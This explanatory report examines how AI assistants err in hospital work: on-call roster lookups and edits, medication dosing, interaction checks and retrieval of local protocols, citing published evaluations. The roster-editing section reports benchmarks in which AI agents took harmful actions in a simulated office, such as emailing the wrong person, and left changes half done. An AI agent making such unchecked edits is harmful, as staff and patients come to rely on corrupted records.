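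Hospitals also differ in how they divide the night. At one Japanese hospital, nurses' evening shift runs from 16:00 to 00:45 and the night shift from 00:00 to 08:45, according to *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025). At 00:30 nurses from both shifts are on duty, but a lookup by date would find only those whose shift began at midnight. The Israeli hospital's night calls last 24 to 26 hours, so they all cross midnight, and the longest must overlap with the next day's call. An app for either hospital must be able to return two names when shifts overlap.

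The word "today" is also ambiguous, because the doctor may want help now or may be planning a review for later on Saturday. If the answer includes the hours, such as "Dr Lim, first call, until 08:00 today", she knows whom to call now and can see that she needs to ask again about later in the day.

### What researchers have measured

No one appears to have published an error rate for any AI on-call lookup. TigerConnect's own marketing page, *Intelligent On-Call Scheduling That Learns From Your Workflows*, claims that its agent responds in under five seconds, cuts the time spent looking up schedules by over 90 percent, and gives information that is "always accurate" because it synchronises with the schedule in real time. Synchronising does not guarantee accuracy, because the schedule itself may be wrong and the agent may still pick the wrong date or role.

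The closest measurements come from general tests of how well models handle dates. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on calendar arithmetic, such as adding minutes across a clock change or converting between time zones. Of 500 questions in everyday wording, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2 percent exactly right and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite answered 57.8 percent exactly right. Adding the rules and the required answer format to the prompt barely changed GPT-5-nano's score but raised Gemini's to 63 percent.

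A hospital should not read these figures as error rates for on-call questions, because both models are small and cheap, the test capped replies at a length that left little room to work through the problem, and many of its questions concern unusual cases such as the hour skipped when clocks go forward. The results are still a good reason to have ordinary code do the date arithmetic, since code does it exactly.

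A high score on such a test would not settle the matter either. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks of reasoning about time largely reward models for recalling how time typically works. A model may well have learned that night shifts usually end in the morning, but someone must tell it that a particular hospital files them under the previous day. Models sometimes fail even at simple conversions. *ProEvent* (2026), a test of agents that pick out events from chats, includes a single example, without an error rate, of the model Qwen3-32B failing to turn a weekday into a date.

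A test from Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan is more useful for designing an on-call tool. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked one model 180 questions about hospital documents under different conditions. In one, the software ran a single search and gave the model the ten best-matching passages, a simple form of RAG. In another, the model could search repeatedly, open documents and run code. Overall accuracy was 81.3 percent with the single search and 97.2 percent with the tools.

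Nearly all of that difference came from questions that required filtering or counting, such as finding every entry that meets a condition. On these questions, the single search led to the right answer 16.7 percent of the time, and the tools did so 87.8 percent of the time. Ten passages are rarely enough when the answer depends on every row of a long table. An on-call question also requires filtering, because the program must find the row with the right service, site, role and hours. A hospital that uploads its roster as a document and lets an assistant search it as it would a protocol is probably using the weaker method.

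The Hokkaido test did not include a roster, and the development team wrote the questions. Even with the tools, about one in eight filtering or counting answers was wrong. A program that takes only a service, a role and a time, and always runs the same query, should do better than a model that designs its own search, though nobody seems to have tested this on a call roster.

### Changing the roster

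When an assistant can only read the on-call roster, a wrong answer misleads the person who asked, but she can catch the mistake by checking the roster. An assistant that can also edit the roster can enter the mistake there, so anyone who checks will find the same wrong name.

Suppose Dr Lim types on a Monday, "Swap my Friday shift with Rao", and means Friday of the following week. The agent swaps this Friday's shift instead. The roster now lists Dr Rao for a night she doesn't know she has been given, and still lists Dr Lim for the night he wanted off. If forty people look up cardiology each night (an invented figure), the error produces eighty wrong answers over the two nights, whereas misreading the date in a lookup would have produced one.

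TigerConnect's agent now does both jobs. The company opened it to early users in February 2025 (HIT Consultant, 2025) and advertises shift swaps that are over 90 percent faster. Its summer 2026 release describes an agent that lets teams "request and execute shift swaps" in plain language (TigerConnect, 2026). According to Tribe AI, the prototype ranked eligible colleagues and presented the best matches for confirmation. TigerConnect's product pages do not explain whether the colleague must also accept before the roster changes.

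The same release includes a link that automatically sends TigerConnect's schedules to Epic, a widely used EHR. This spares staff from exporting them by hand and removes one source of the copying errors that Wong found. But the link would also copy a mistaken swap into Epic, so a nurse who compared the two schedules would find no discrepancy.

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) measured how often agents make harmful changes in a simulated office. The agents were given 690 tasks involving a calendar, email, customer records and similar data, and a program checked the state of the databases afterwards. In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43 percent of the tasks and did something harmful in 26 percent, such as emailing the wrong person. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent and did harm in 1.9 percent. Cheaper models did much worse. For example, GPT-5.4-mini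 completed 58.8 percent and did harm in 30.3 percent. The risk of letting an assistant edit a roster therefore depends heavily on which model the vendor chooses.

Rates in a real hospital could well be higher, since a real calendar holds years of events and the benchmark's answers have been public since 2024. In one of the remaining failures, the search tool returned at most five results at a time, and a model that received five calendar events assumed it had seen them all. At the Israeli hospital, which has nine night calls, a model that made the same assumption about the roster would miss four of the doctors on duty.

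An assistant can also leave a change half finished. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was told to reschedule an event but created a new one and left the original in place. On a call roster, that would leave two doctors listed for one shift. The agent concluded from its failure that it should query the calendar after every change and confirm that the old event was gone. This check takes almost no effort, and a scheduling program could make it compulsory.

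Ordinary code can also reject a bad roster before anyone sees it. Vivekanantha, Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Rule-Compliant and Equitable Call Schedules for Orthopedic Surgery Residents*, had GPT-5.2 draw up month-long rosters for imaginary trainee surgeons under 14 rules, such as that nobody works two days in a row. A separate program checked each draft and made the model start again if it found a violation. In the simpler months, all 15 runs produced a valid roster, with no violations along the way. In the months when junior trainees needed a senior as backup, 13 of 15 runs succeeded, but the checker rejected 12 of the 25 rosters that the model completed.

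A checker of this kind tests whether a roster is allowed, not whether it is correct. It would pass Dr Lim's mistaken swap if Dr Rao was free that Friday, and it would not detect that someone had called in sick. In *Artificial Intelligence for Hospital Scheduling*, Biot, Tabbuso and Marechal (2026) used ChatGPT at a Belgian hospital to write the spreadsheet code that builds the on-call roster. They found that most errors came from ambiguously worded rules or incomplete cell references, and that a person always had to review the result when someone was unexpectedly absent.

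### From a spoken request to a draft

Two versions of one device show the difference between an assistant that writes directly and one that prepares a draft. Both handle patients' appointments rather than call rosters, but the steps are much the same.

*MDwAIstScheduler* (Mardian, April 2026) describes a voice assistant that a doctor wears on the belt, under a lab coat. The doctor says, for example, "Schedule a follow-up with Mr. Smith next Tuesday at 2". The device sends the recording to Google's speech service for transcription. A language model then extracts the date, time, duration, attendee and description, and the program creates the event in Google Calendar.

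Each step can introduce an error. The speech service may mishear the name, or the practice may have two patients called Smith. If the doctor speaks on Monday 7 December, "next Tuesday" could mean the 8th or the 15th. The April version created the event without asking for confirmation, and clarifying questions about ambiguous requests were left for future work. Because the design was meant to spare the doctor from looking at a screen, she might learn of a mistake only when the patient failed to appear.

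The version that Mardian and Liu presented in August (*MDwAIstScheduler*, 2026) sends its output to the EHR as a draft. It handles prescriptions and laboratory orders as well as scheduling. The entries wait in a queue marked "Requiring Action", and nothing enters the record until the physician signs or edits them. If the model picks the wrong date, the physician has a chance to correct it before anyone else relies on it.

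The language model's output was adequate for 96 of 98 test sentences (98 percent) of the kind clinicians say. With so few sentences, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent. Only some of the sentences concerned appointments, and the speech recogniser was tested separately, so the figure excludes its errors. Mardian and Liu have not yet tested the device with practising physicians, and a draft protects patients only if the physician reads it before signing.

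The same approach would suit shift swaps. The agent could prepare the swap, show both doctors the old and new entries with full dates, and change the roster only after both accept. Dr Lim is much more likely to catch the error if the entry reads "Friday 18 December, 20:00 to 08:00" than if it reads "your Friday shift".

### Numbers that belong to a role

Several hospitals have made it easier to reach the right doctor, without AI, by assigning the contact number to the role instead of the person. Whoever takes over the shift forwards the number to their pager or phone. In the midnight example, a number for "cardiology, first call" would reach Dr Lim at 00:30 whichever date the app used.

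Stanford's hospital gave each team its own pager. Shieh, Chi and colleagues (2014) report in *Assigning a team-based pager for on-call physicians reduces paging errors* that nurses in many specialties became substantially more confident that they knew how to contact the right physician. The improvement was greatest in the services that had communicated worst. Despite the title, this result reflects nurses' perceptions, not a count of wrong pages.

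In Toronto, Wong's team removed pager numbers from around the ward and put them in one online system linked to the doctors' schedules. Nurses could then type "Team A" to reach whichever doctor was answering for that team. The hospital did not have to buy anything, and Wong told HealthDay that he spent about two hours a month maintaining the system. He also said it made nurses think of physicians "as a role instead of a person".

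Another Canadian hospital did count pages. In *Paging the Right Resident the First Time on General Internal Medicine*, Carson, Gottheil and colleagues (2019) report trying several changes together, such as showing each day's assignments on screens and forwarding pagers while residents (doctors in specialist training) were in teaching sessions. Weekday pages fell from 133 to 82 per team per week, and the share of residents who often or always received pages about someone else's patient fell from 50 to 26.7 percent. The first figure counts all pages, not only misdirected ones, but both results are consistent with fewer misdirected pages.

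New technology can undo such a fix. Stanford introduced secure text messaging in 2018, and each service developed its own way of listing its doctors. *Covering provider* (Joshi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) describes how a patient who had moved between teams could have five doctors listed, two of them from the previous team. An assistant that read those records would have had no sound basis for choosing among the doctors. The hospital created a "Covering Provider" role that only one person can hold at a time, so assigning the incoming doctor automatically removes the outgoing one.

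After a trial of the new role, nurses reported fewer cases in which a patient had several doctors assigned, and both nurses and residents were more satisfied. The evidence that wrong contacts became less frequent is weaker. Nurses' typical answer fell from several times a week to several times a month, but the paper gives two P values for this change, one statistically significant (0.034) and one not (0.144). Only 19 of 95 nurses answered the second survey.

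A role's number also suits an assistant that works from a copy of the hospital's data. The number seldom changes, so the formula for stale answers gives a low chance of error even if the copy is weeks old. The arrangement fails when the outgoing doctor forgets to forward the number, which the app cannot detect. If the app shows the rostered name beside the number, the caller can at least notice that someone else has answered.

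## Wrong answers to prescribing questions

The night-shift doctor's third question is what dose to give. To answer it, an assistant has to combine the usual dose from a drug reference with the facts in the patient's record. Researchers have tested such answers far more often than answers about stock or rosters. In most of these tests, assistants get the main recommendation right more often than they include everything that should go with it.

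### The facts behind one dose

The dose of piperacillin-tazobactam depends first on the indication, the condition the doctor is treating. The standard US adult dose is 3.375 grams every six hours for most infections and 4.5 grams for pneumonia caught in hospital. It falls if the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. Doctors often estimate this from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The Cockcroft–Gault formula converts that level into a clearance in millilitres per minute:

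(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Suppose two patients both have a creatinine of 1.4. A 45-year-old man who weighs 80 kg has a clearance of about 75 and gets the full dose. An 82-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg has a clearance of about 24, and her dose for most infections drops to 2.25 grams. An assistant that receives only the creatinine level can't distinguish between the two patients. The formula also assumes that creatinine is steady, which it often isn't in sepsis, so even a doctor who has every number may still have to use her judgment.

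To check for interactions, the assistant needs a list of all the patient's drugs, including those bought without a prescription. A patient taking ten drugs has 45 possible pairs to check. The assistant also needs to know whether the patient is pregnant, because some drugs should not be used in pregnancy at any dose. To suggest a substitute, it needs to know the patient's allergies and why the first drug is unsuitable, and it must work out a new dose, because equal weights of two drugs rarely have equal effects.

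The answer must then be an order that a nurse or pharmacist can carry out, stating the drug, its strength and form, the amount, the route and the frequency. A dose that is right for a slow-release tablet can be wrong for the ordinary tablet of the same drug.

### A urinary infection without the pregnancy

In 2024 Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat an imaginary patient with a urinary tract infection. He deliberately left out that she was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that would have put the fetus at risk, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?*

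An LLM writes a likely answer to the question as worded, and for a urinary infection that answer suits a patient who isn't pregnant. A pharmacist would probably have asked about pregnancy first. Copilot answered without asking, so a doctor who had forgotten to mention the pregnancy would have had no hint that it mattered.

This example was a single question about an invented patient, and Bonis's company sells UpToDate, a rival source of advice. It shows one way Copilot could fail but gives no error rate, and Copilot has changed since. Still, a busy doctor typing on a phone could easily leave out a fact.

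A commentary on KevinMD (2026), a website for physicians' writing, argues that good dosing tools ask clinicians for missing context. A developer could list the facts that can change each drug's dose and make the assistant ask for any it lacks. Otherwise, the assistant could state its assumptions, for example "for an adult who is not pregnant and has normal kidney function". An assistant inside the EHR can look up some of these facts itself, though the record won't show a pregnancy if nobody has tested for it.

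A model may also miss a fact stated in the question. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems*, tested eight models on 48 questions on one day in February 2025. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the contradiction in a prescription for a woman diagnosed with an enlarged prostate. None of the models flagged that another prescription exceeded a seven-day limit on diazepam, a sedative.

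### Wrong drugs and wrong doses

*Large language models management of medications*, by Henry, Xu and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could write an ordinary medication order. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave it the names of 38 drugs, and two pharmacists assessed the orders it wrote. Twenty-five orders (65.8 percent) had no medication or abbreviation errors. Six had medication errors, and eight used abbreviations badly. GPT-4o invented one abbreviation, "QIDAC", which would mean four times a day with meals.

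The drug errors look like ordinary orders. GPT-4o ordered 150 mg of the antidepressant bupropion twice a day, which is right for the sustained-release tablet, but it didn't specify that tablet. The pharmacists took the order to mean the immediate-release tablet, which doesn't come in that strength and needs three or four doses a day. For an anti-diarrhoea drug, GPT-4o gave the right dose in milligrams but ordered one tablet instead of the two needed for that dose.

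The researchers also asked GPT-4o to list every form and strength of 290 drugs. It gave a complete and correct list for 138 of them (47.6 percent) and invented an average of 1.14 products per drug. Drugs with fewer than five products averaged 0.79 errors, and those with more than ten averaged 6.08. Neither test involved a patient, so both measured basic drug knowledge, not the ability to adjust a dose.

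Independent tests of newer models on patient-specific prescribing are scarce and small. In *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare*, first posted in 2025 and since extended to newer models, two reviewers rated answers about 12 patient profiles without knowing which model wrote them. With RAG, GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, averaged between 4.5 and 4.9 on each of five measures, and it was the only one of the four models whose scores rose on all five when it used RAG. These scores are good, but twelve patients are far too few to reveal a dangerous error that occurs in one answer in a hundred.

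Evidence on OpenEvidence is also thin, despite its wide use. In July, Pharmacy Times (2026) reported that a literature search had found only two studies of the accuracy of its drug information. In another study, in September, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing a miscarriage with research that did not apply (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026). These findings show that serious errors occur, but not how often.

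Doximity, which sells a competing product, released its own dosing comparison in October. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's new dose verification tool, DoseCheck, outperformed general-purpose models, which the company called rife with errors. Hughes describes the research as Doximity's latest attempt to stand out as large AI companies move into healthcare. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) also treats the tool's launch as part of the company's competitive positioning.

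Doximity's main claim is plausible, since a tool built to check doses should do it better than a general model. The size of the advantage depends on who chose the questions, whether those questions suited DoseCheck's database, and whether the rival models received the same patient facts. A hospital should ask for the questions and the marking scheme, then repeat the comparison with orders from its own wards.

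### Missed interactions and false alarms

Henry and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 83 lists of three to six drugs. Each list contained either one interaction or none. They asked the model about each list five times without web search and five times with a single search allowed. They took the correct answers from Lexicomp, a commercial drug reference.

Web search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7 to 69.2 percent. But on lists with no interaction, the median share fell from 100 to 40 percent, so for a typical list of this kind the model raised a false alarm in three of its five attempts. One likely reason is that searching for several drug names and the word "interaction" brings up pages about interactions, including minor ones that Lexicomp doesn't count.

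A tool with this weakness would produce mostly false alarms, because most prescriptions are safe. Suppose 10 of every 100 drug lists contain an important interaction and the tool catches 7 of them (both figures are invented). If it also flags 60 percent of the safe lists, it raises 54 false alarms, and only about one warning in nine is real. Doctors who look up every warning lose time, those who believe every warning may withhold useful drugs, and those who learn to ignore warnings will eventually miss an important interaction that the tool caught.

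### Correct answers with something missing

The best test with questions from hospital wards is *Evaluation of inpatient medication guidance from an artificial intelligence chatbot* (Beavers, Schell and colleagues, 2023). It compared answers to 200 real questions about inpatients' drugs from an unnamed chatbot, a medication database and clinical pharmacists. Pharmacists, prescribers and nurses rated the answers without knowing their source. An answer counted as acceptable if its average rating was within three points of the average for the pharmacists' answer.

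| | Chatbot | Medication database |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 80% | 97% |
| Acceptable for correctness | 85% | 88% |
| Acceptable for completeness | 65% | 76% |
| Acceptable for safety | 71% | 83% |
| Acceptable for usefulness | 68% | 81% |

The chatbot nearly matched the database on correctness but scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower on the other measures. If the percentages refer to the questions each source answered, the chatbot gave an acceptably safe answer to about 114 of the 200 questions and the database to about 161. Part of that gap comes from the 40 questions the chatbot did not answer. An unanswered question takes up the doctor's time but does not mislead her.

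Li and colleagues similarly found that three-quarters of the models they tested omitted critical contraindications, which are conditions that rule a drug out. One was inflammation of the optic nerve, which rules out ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug. Most of the models still averaged more than 8 out of 10, partly because the marking scheme deducted only two points for an incomplete answer, even one that left out a dangerous contraindication.

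In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from omissions directly. They started from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, disguised the patients' identities and wrote ten variants of each case. Physicians, most of them specialists, then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting each one could cause.

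The study tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that use RAG. A doctor who followed their advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for a doctor who did nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

Some of those omissions matter less than the figure suggests. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the missing items were about counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may arrange without advice. The cases came from outpatient care, and Wu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients. The benchmark also scores dosing crudely. A model that names the right drug at the wrong dose gets half credit, whether the dose is slightly off or dangerous,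 unless the experts listed that dose as a separate harmful action.

The companies have argued over the ranking. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Doximity Ask, Doximity's general assistant, had ranked first, and that OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected to letting an AI system with a perfect memory retake the test. Wu and colleagues disclose that one company asked for a repeat because it had been updating its system, and they publish both results. They also trained two models to memorise the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems studied showed that pattern. The dispute does not affect the finding about omissions, which holds across the systems.

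*IatroBench* (2026) also suggests that models' answers do more harm through omissions than through harmful advice, though its method is weaker. Across six models, average scores for harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while scores for harmful advice were below 0.5 for four models and 0.61 for the worst. Anthropic's model Opus graded the answers and also received the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

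One cause may be the text that models are trained on. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models, on multiple-choice questions with five options. Accuracy on what a drug treats rose from about 32 to 50 percent as the models grew. Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22 and 27 percent at every size, and guessing would give 20 percent. The paper also found that Wikipedia mentioned 101 of the 600 uses in the test but only 40 of the 600 contraindications. The largest commercial models surely answer more of these questions correctly, but they are also trained on text that puts a drug's uses first and its warnings in long lists.

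A clinician's plan can be incomplete even when the assistant's answer is complete. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for six cases each. Access to GPT-5.4 modestly improved their plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested.

### Which errors a prescriber would notice

The judgments in this table come from reasoning about what appears on the doctor's screen. Nobody has measured them side by side.

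| Error | What the prescriber sees | Would she notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | A name she can compare with her own choice | Often, unless the drug is wrong because of a fact she forgot to mention |
| Wrong dose | A plausible number | Usually if it is ten times too high for a drug she knows; seldom if only the frequency or tablet type is wrong |
| Missed interaction | No warning, just as with a safe combination | Seldom, unless another system checks the order |
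| False alarm | A warning that names two drugs | Yes, and she can look the pair up, though she may simply drop a useful drug |
| Omission | A sound but incomplete plan | Least often, because nothing on the screen is wrong |

Later checks catch some of these errors. The pharmacy's software would probably reject an order for a 150 mg immediate-release bupropion tablet because no such product exists. But software has no order to reject when nobody orders a necessary blood test. Such omissions were the most common severe error in Wu and colleagues' study, and they are also the errors that doctors and computers are least likely to catch.

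### Rule-based checkers

Hospitals had software to check for drug interactions long before LLMs. A rule-based checker has a table of drug pairs, each with a severity and some advice. When a doctor orders a drug, the program compares it with every drug on the patient's list and shows an alert whenever a pair matches a rule. For a patient on ten drugs, it checks all 45 pairs, and it gives the same result every time. If a rule is wrong, a pharmacist can find and correct it.

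The checker misses any interaction that nobody has coded and any drug that isn't on the list. It also doesn't cover some orders. For example, the manual for the US Department of Veterans Affairs' dosing check has a section on exclusions (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2018). A checker can also raise an alert when the risk hardly matters, such as when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

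An LLM can take such a history into account, respond to a herbal remedy mentioned in a note, or explain what to monitor if the patient must have both drugs. But its answer can change from one attempt to the next. The 40 percent median in Henry and colleagues' test means GPT-4o contradicted itself about typical safe lists, although the wording was identical each time. In Wu and colleagues' study, every model did worse when the case included altered details that should have made no difference. A rule-based checker ignores any detail that isn't in its rules, so irrelevant details don't change its answer, but it also misses relevant ones that its rules don't cover.

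Potassium dosing shows why neither kind of software is enough alone. Doctors replace potassium routinely, yet even a small dosing error can stop the heart. MedAgentBench, a test for AI agents, includes a task in which the agent doses potassium by a single rule. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on LLMs and potassium, argues that the task doesn't reflect the clinical complexity or safety concerns of replacing potassium. An agent could apply the rule correctly and still harm a patient with failing kidneys if the rule doesn't account for kidney function.

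Since the two methods fail in different ways, a hospital can use both. The doctor can discuss the choice of drug with the LLM, and the checker can test the resulting order before anyone signs it. The checker catches coded interactions that the LLM missed, but not omissions, because it examines only what the doctor has ordered.

### Taking the dose from a database

Some assistants take doses from a database that pharmacists have checked, instead of having the LLM generate them. The LLM identifies the drug, the indication and the relevant patient facts from the question. Ordinary code uses these to look up the dose and inserts it into the reply unchanged. The LLM writes only the explanation around it. This should prevent invented doses and give the same dose each time a question is asked.

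Commercial products use drug references in different ways to answer prescribing questions. Doximity says about 30 percent of the questions put to Doximity Ask concern drugs. As a user types a drug's name, the app can show one of more than 3,200 reviewed drug summaries, which the company says appear "without any AI-generated text". The doctor then has to find the line that applies to her patient. UpToDate Expert AI answers dosing questions with support from the Lexidrug reference, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Align dosing decisions across care teams*. If the model writes out the dose itself, it could still copy the number wrongly or omit a condition attached to it.

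A checked database does not help if the software looks up the wrong entry. The woman with a clearance of 24 would get a dose one and a half times too high if the model failed to pass on her kidney function and the code used the standard entry by default. That dose would come from a trusted reference, so a doctor who checked it there would find that it matched.

The handover between the model and the code can also create errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) examined phone software in which a small language model picks drug names out of a scanned prescription and a rule-based step, supposedly the safer part of the system, attaches the dosing details. The rule-based step introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. It searched 50 characters on either side of each name, which sometimes took it into the next drug's line. It gave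 atorvastatin, a once-daily cholesterol drug, the twice-daily schedule of the diabetes drug metformin.

The database may be incomplete. The one that Beavers and colleagues tested had no answer to 3 percent of the questions, and raters found only 76 percent of its answers acceptably complete. When the software finds no entry, the LLM must not supply a dose from its training, because the doctor would assume the dose had been checked. The assistant should decline to answer and give her the on-call pharmacist's phone number.

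## Errors in searching hospital protocols

The night-shift doctor's last question is what the hospital's sepsis protocol requires. Most errors here arise because the software finds the wrong part of the text or changes the meaning when rewriting it. Outdated copies are a smaller problem than they are for rosters or stock. The evidence is also much better, because teams in Oxford, London, Singapore, São Paulo and north Wales have tested tools for searching local guidance.

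### From a folder of files to a cited answer

A RAG tool searches protocols that someone has collected from the intranet, shared drives and departments' own folders. That person may well find two versions of the sepsis protocol. If they upload both, the search has no good way to prefer the current one, because the versions may be identical except for one antibiotic. The doctor can then get last year's antibiotic, with a citation to a real but outdated protocol. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The simplest protection is a rule that uploading a new version removes the old one.

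Protocols can also lose their dates when developers prepare them for searching. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* (Morales, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for the antibiotic guide at Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. The guide records its version and revision dates, but the developers stored those details in a separate passage for each protocol. Passages containing doses were labeled with the protocol's name and issuing body, but not its date.

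The software next cuts the files into passages. It split the São Paulo guide into 249, with a target size of 1,000 characters each. Tables are the hardest part to cut. In the guide's meningitis table, the row for the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* gives ceftriaxone as the first choice, cefepime as the alternative, and meropenem for patients allergic to beta-lactams, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin. The developers merged each row's columns into one passage, which keeps the drugs with the right bacterium. But if the column headings stay only at the top of the table, the language model receives three drugs with no label showing which is for allergic patients, and it could suggest cefepime, which is itself a beta-lactam. Copying the headings into every row prevents this.

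When a question arrives, the software ranks the passages against it. The São Paulo tool compares the question's list of numbers, *A*, with each passage's list, *B*, by calculating their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*A* · *B*) ÷ (|*A*| × |*B*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is lower for texts with less in common. A high score means that a passage is about the same subject as the question, but the passage may not apply to the patient. Suppose a doctor asks for the ceftriaxone dose for a four-year-old with meningitis. A passage about adults matches the drug and the disease and differs only in the age. The children's protocol may score lower if it gives the dose by weight in a table headed "CNS infections". The São Paulo guide covers only adults, so its closest passage would always be about adults.

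This example is based on reasoning, not measurement. A developer can label each passage with an age group and filter by that label before ranking, but the filter needs the patient's age, which a hurried doctor may not type.

Researchers have found that retrieval often fails. Twenty physicians tried the São Paulo tool on ten simulated cases and returned 120 responses. The tool retrieved the protocol in 100 of them, and 71 of those were correct, or about 59 percent of the total. Morales and colleagues blame most of the wrong antibiotic recommendations on failure to retrieve the right protocol, which they blame on how the physicians phrased their questions. The tool used GPT-4, and a newer model might handle odd phrasing better, but it still couldn't use a passage that the search didn't return.

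The language model then writes the answer, and it may drop an exception. A sepsis protocol might require piperacillin-tazobactam within an hour, except for patients allergic to penicillin. A summary short enough for a phone screen can easily omit the allergy exception. The exception may also be in the next passage of the protocol, which the model never received.

Finally, the tool links to its source. The link shows where the tool searched, but the passage may not support every sentence of the answer. A link to the exact paragraph is far more useful than one to a forty-page PDF, provided that clinicians open it.

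### The Oxford antibiotic chatbot

The fullest test of a hospital RAG tool comes from Oxford University Hospitals. *An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the team built, which answers only from the hospitals' own antibiotic guidelines. It finds relevant sections by matching keywords and comparing lists of numbers that represent the text. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, then writes the answer. The team ran the model locally instead of sending questions to an outside company.

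The team first gave the chatbot 200 simulated questions. It attempted 186 (93 percent). Of those answers, 162 (87 percent) were fully correct, 14 (8 percent) partly correct and 10 (5 percent) incorrect. It therefore gave fully correct answers to 81 percent of all 200 questions. A language model graded the answers and could also misread a guideline, so these figures may include grading errors.

People wrote another 66 questions, and at least two infection specialists reviewed each answer. Of the 57 questions the guidelines covered, the chatbot answered 46 (81 percent) fully correctly and 10 (18 percent) partly correctly. A version that worked in several stages answered 84 percent fully correctly, or about two more questions, but took a median of 15 seconds instead of 12.

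Answers rated "partly correct" often contained errors, not just omissions. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that about 86 percent of the answers contained no incorrect content, and that the errors in the rest included unsuitable antibiotics and wrong doses. If that percentage refers to the same 57 questions, about eight answers contained an error, although the specialists rated at most one as wholly incorrect. A wrong dose is harder for a doctor to spot when most of the answer is right.

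The chatbot did worse in complex cases, such as patients with impaired kidneys. This would be expected from how RAG works, because the tool has to find the usual dose, find the adjustment for kidney function, which may be in a different section, and apply the correct adjustment to the patient. *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* also lists wrong dose adjustment for kidney impairment among the most common errors in the harmful answers of another antibiotic chatbot, which interpreted a rapid test for bacteria in the blood. Evaluators rated 63 percent of that chatbot's treatment recommendations as optimal, compared with 94 percent of those made by the hospital's antibiotic specialists.

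To measure how much the guidelines contributed, Eyre and colleagues also tested the same small model without them. It gave fully correct answers to only 21 of 186 simulated questions (11 percent). GPT-5.4, a far more powerful model, gave fully correct answers to 92 of 200 (46 percent) without the guidelines, which was still a lower share than the small model achieved with them.

The test compared answers with Oxford's own guidelines, so some answers counted as wrong may have been appropriate in another city. They were still wrong for a doctor in Oxford, because hospitals choose antibiotics partly based on which drugs local bacteria resist. Eyre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot needs further safety measures before routine use.

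### Fifteen prescriptions without an error

A study of a commercial tool, Ask Eolas, had a much more favourable result. Ask Eolas is also a RAG system that draws on a hospital's own antibiotic guidelines, and it links each recommendation to its source. *Zero Prescribing Errors*, a post by Kelly on the vendor's website, describes how Waldock and colleagues at Imperial College London tested it with 45 doctors, pharmacists and prescribing nurses at a large London teaching hospital. They randomly assigned 15 participants each to Ask Eolas, the company's ordinary guideline app and the hospital's PDF guidelines, and had them all write prescriptions for simulated patients. A prescription counted as inaccurate if the drug, route, dose or duration was wrong, or if the prescriber failed to consider local resistance.

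All 15 people using Ask Eolas prescribed accurately, while six of the 15 using the app and eight of the 15 using the PDFs made an error. The most common errors with the PDFs were in dose and duration, and Kelly attributes them to people misreading complicated layouts.

The difference between Ask Eolas and the PDFs is too large to plausibly be due to chance. None of the fifteen Ask Eolas users made an error, but even if each had an 18 percent chance of making one, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them did. The study therefore supports the claim that the tool helped, but not the vendor's claim that it "eliminates" errors.

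Using only a few cases also limits the result. If all fifteen participants worked through the same cases, the tool had to find the right passages for only those cases. Adding another fifteen participants would show more about how people use the answers, but little about whether the search would work for other cases of infection. A larger set of questions exposed the Oxford chatbot's trouble with kidney impairment.

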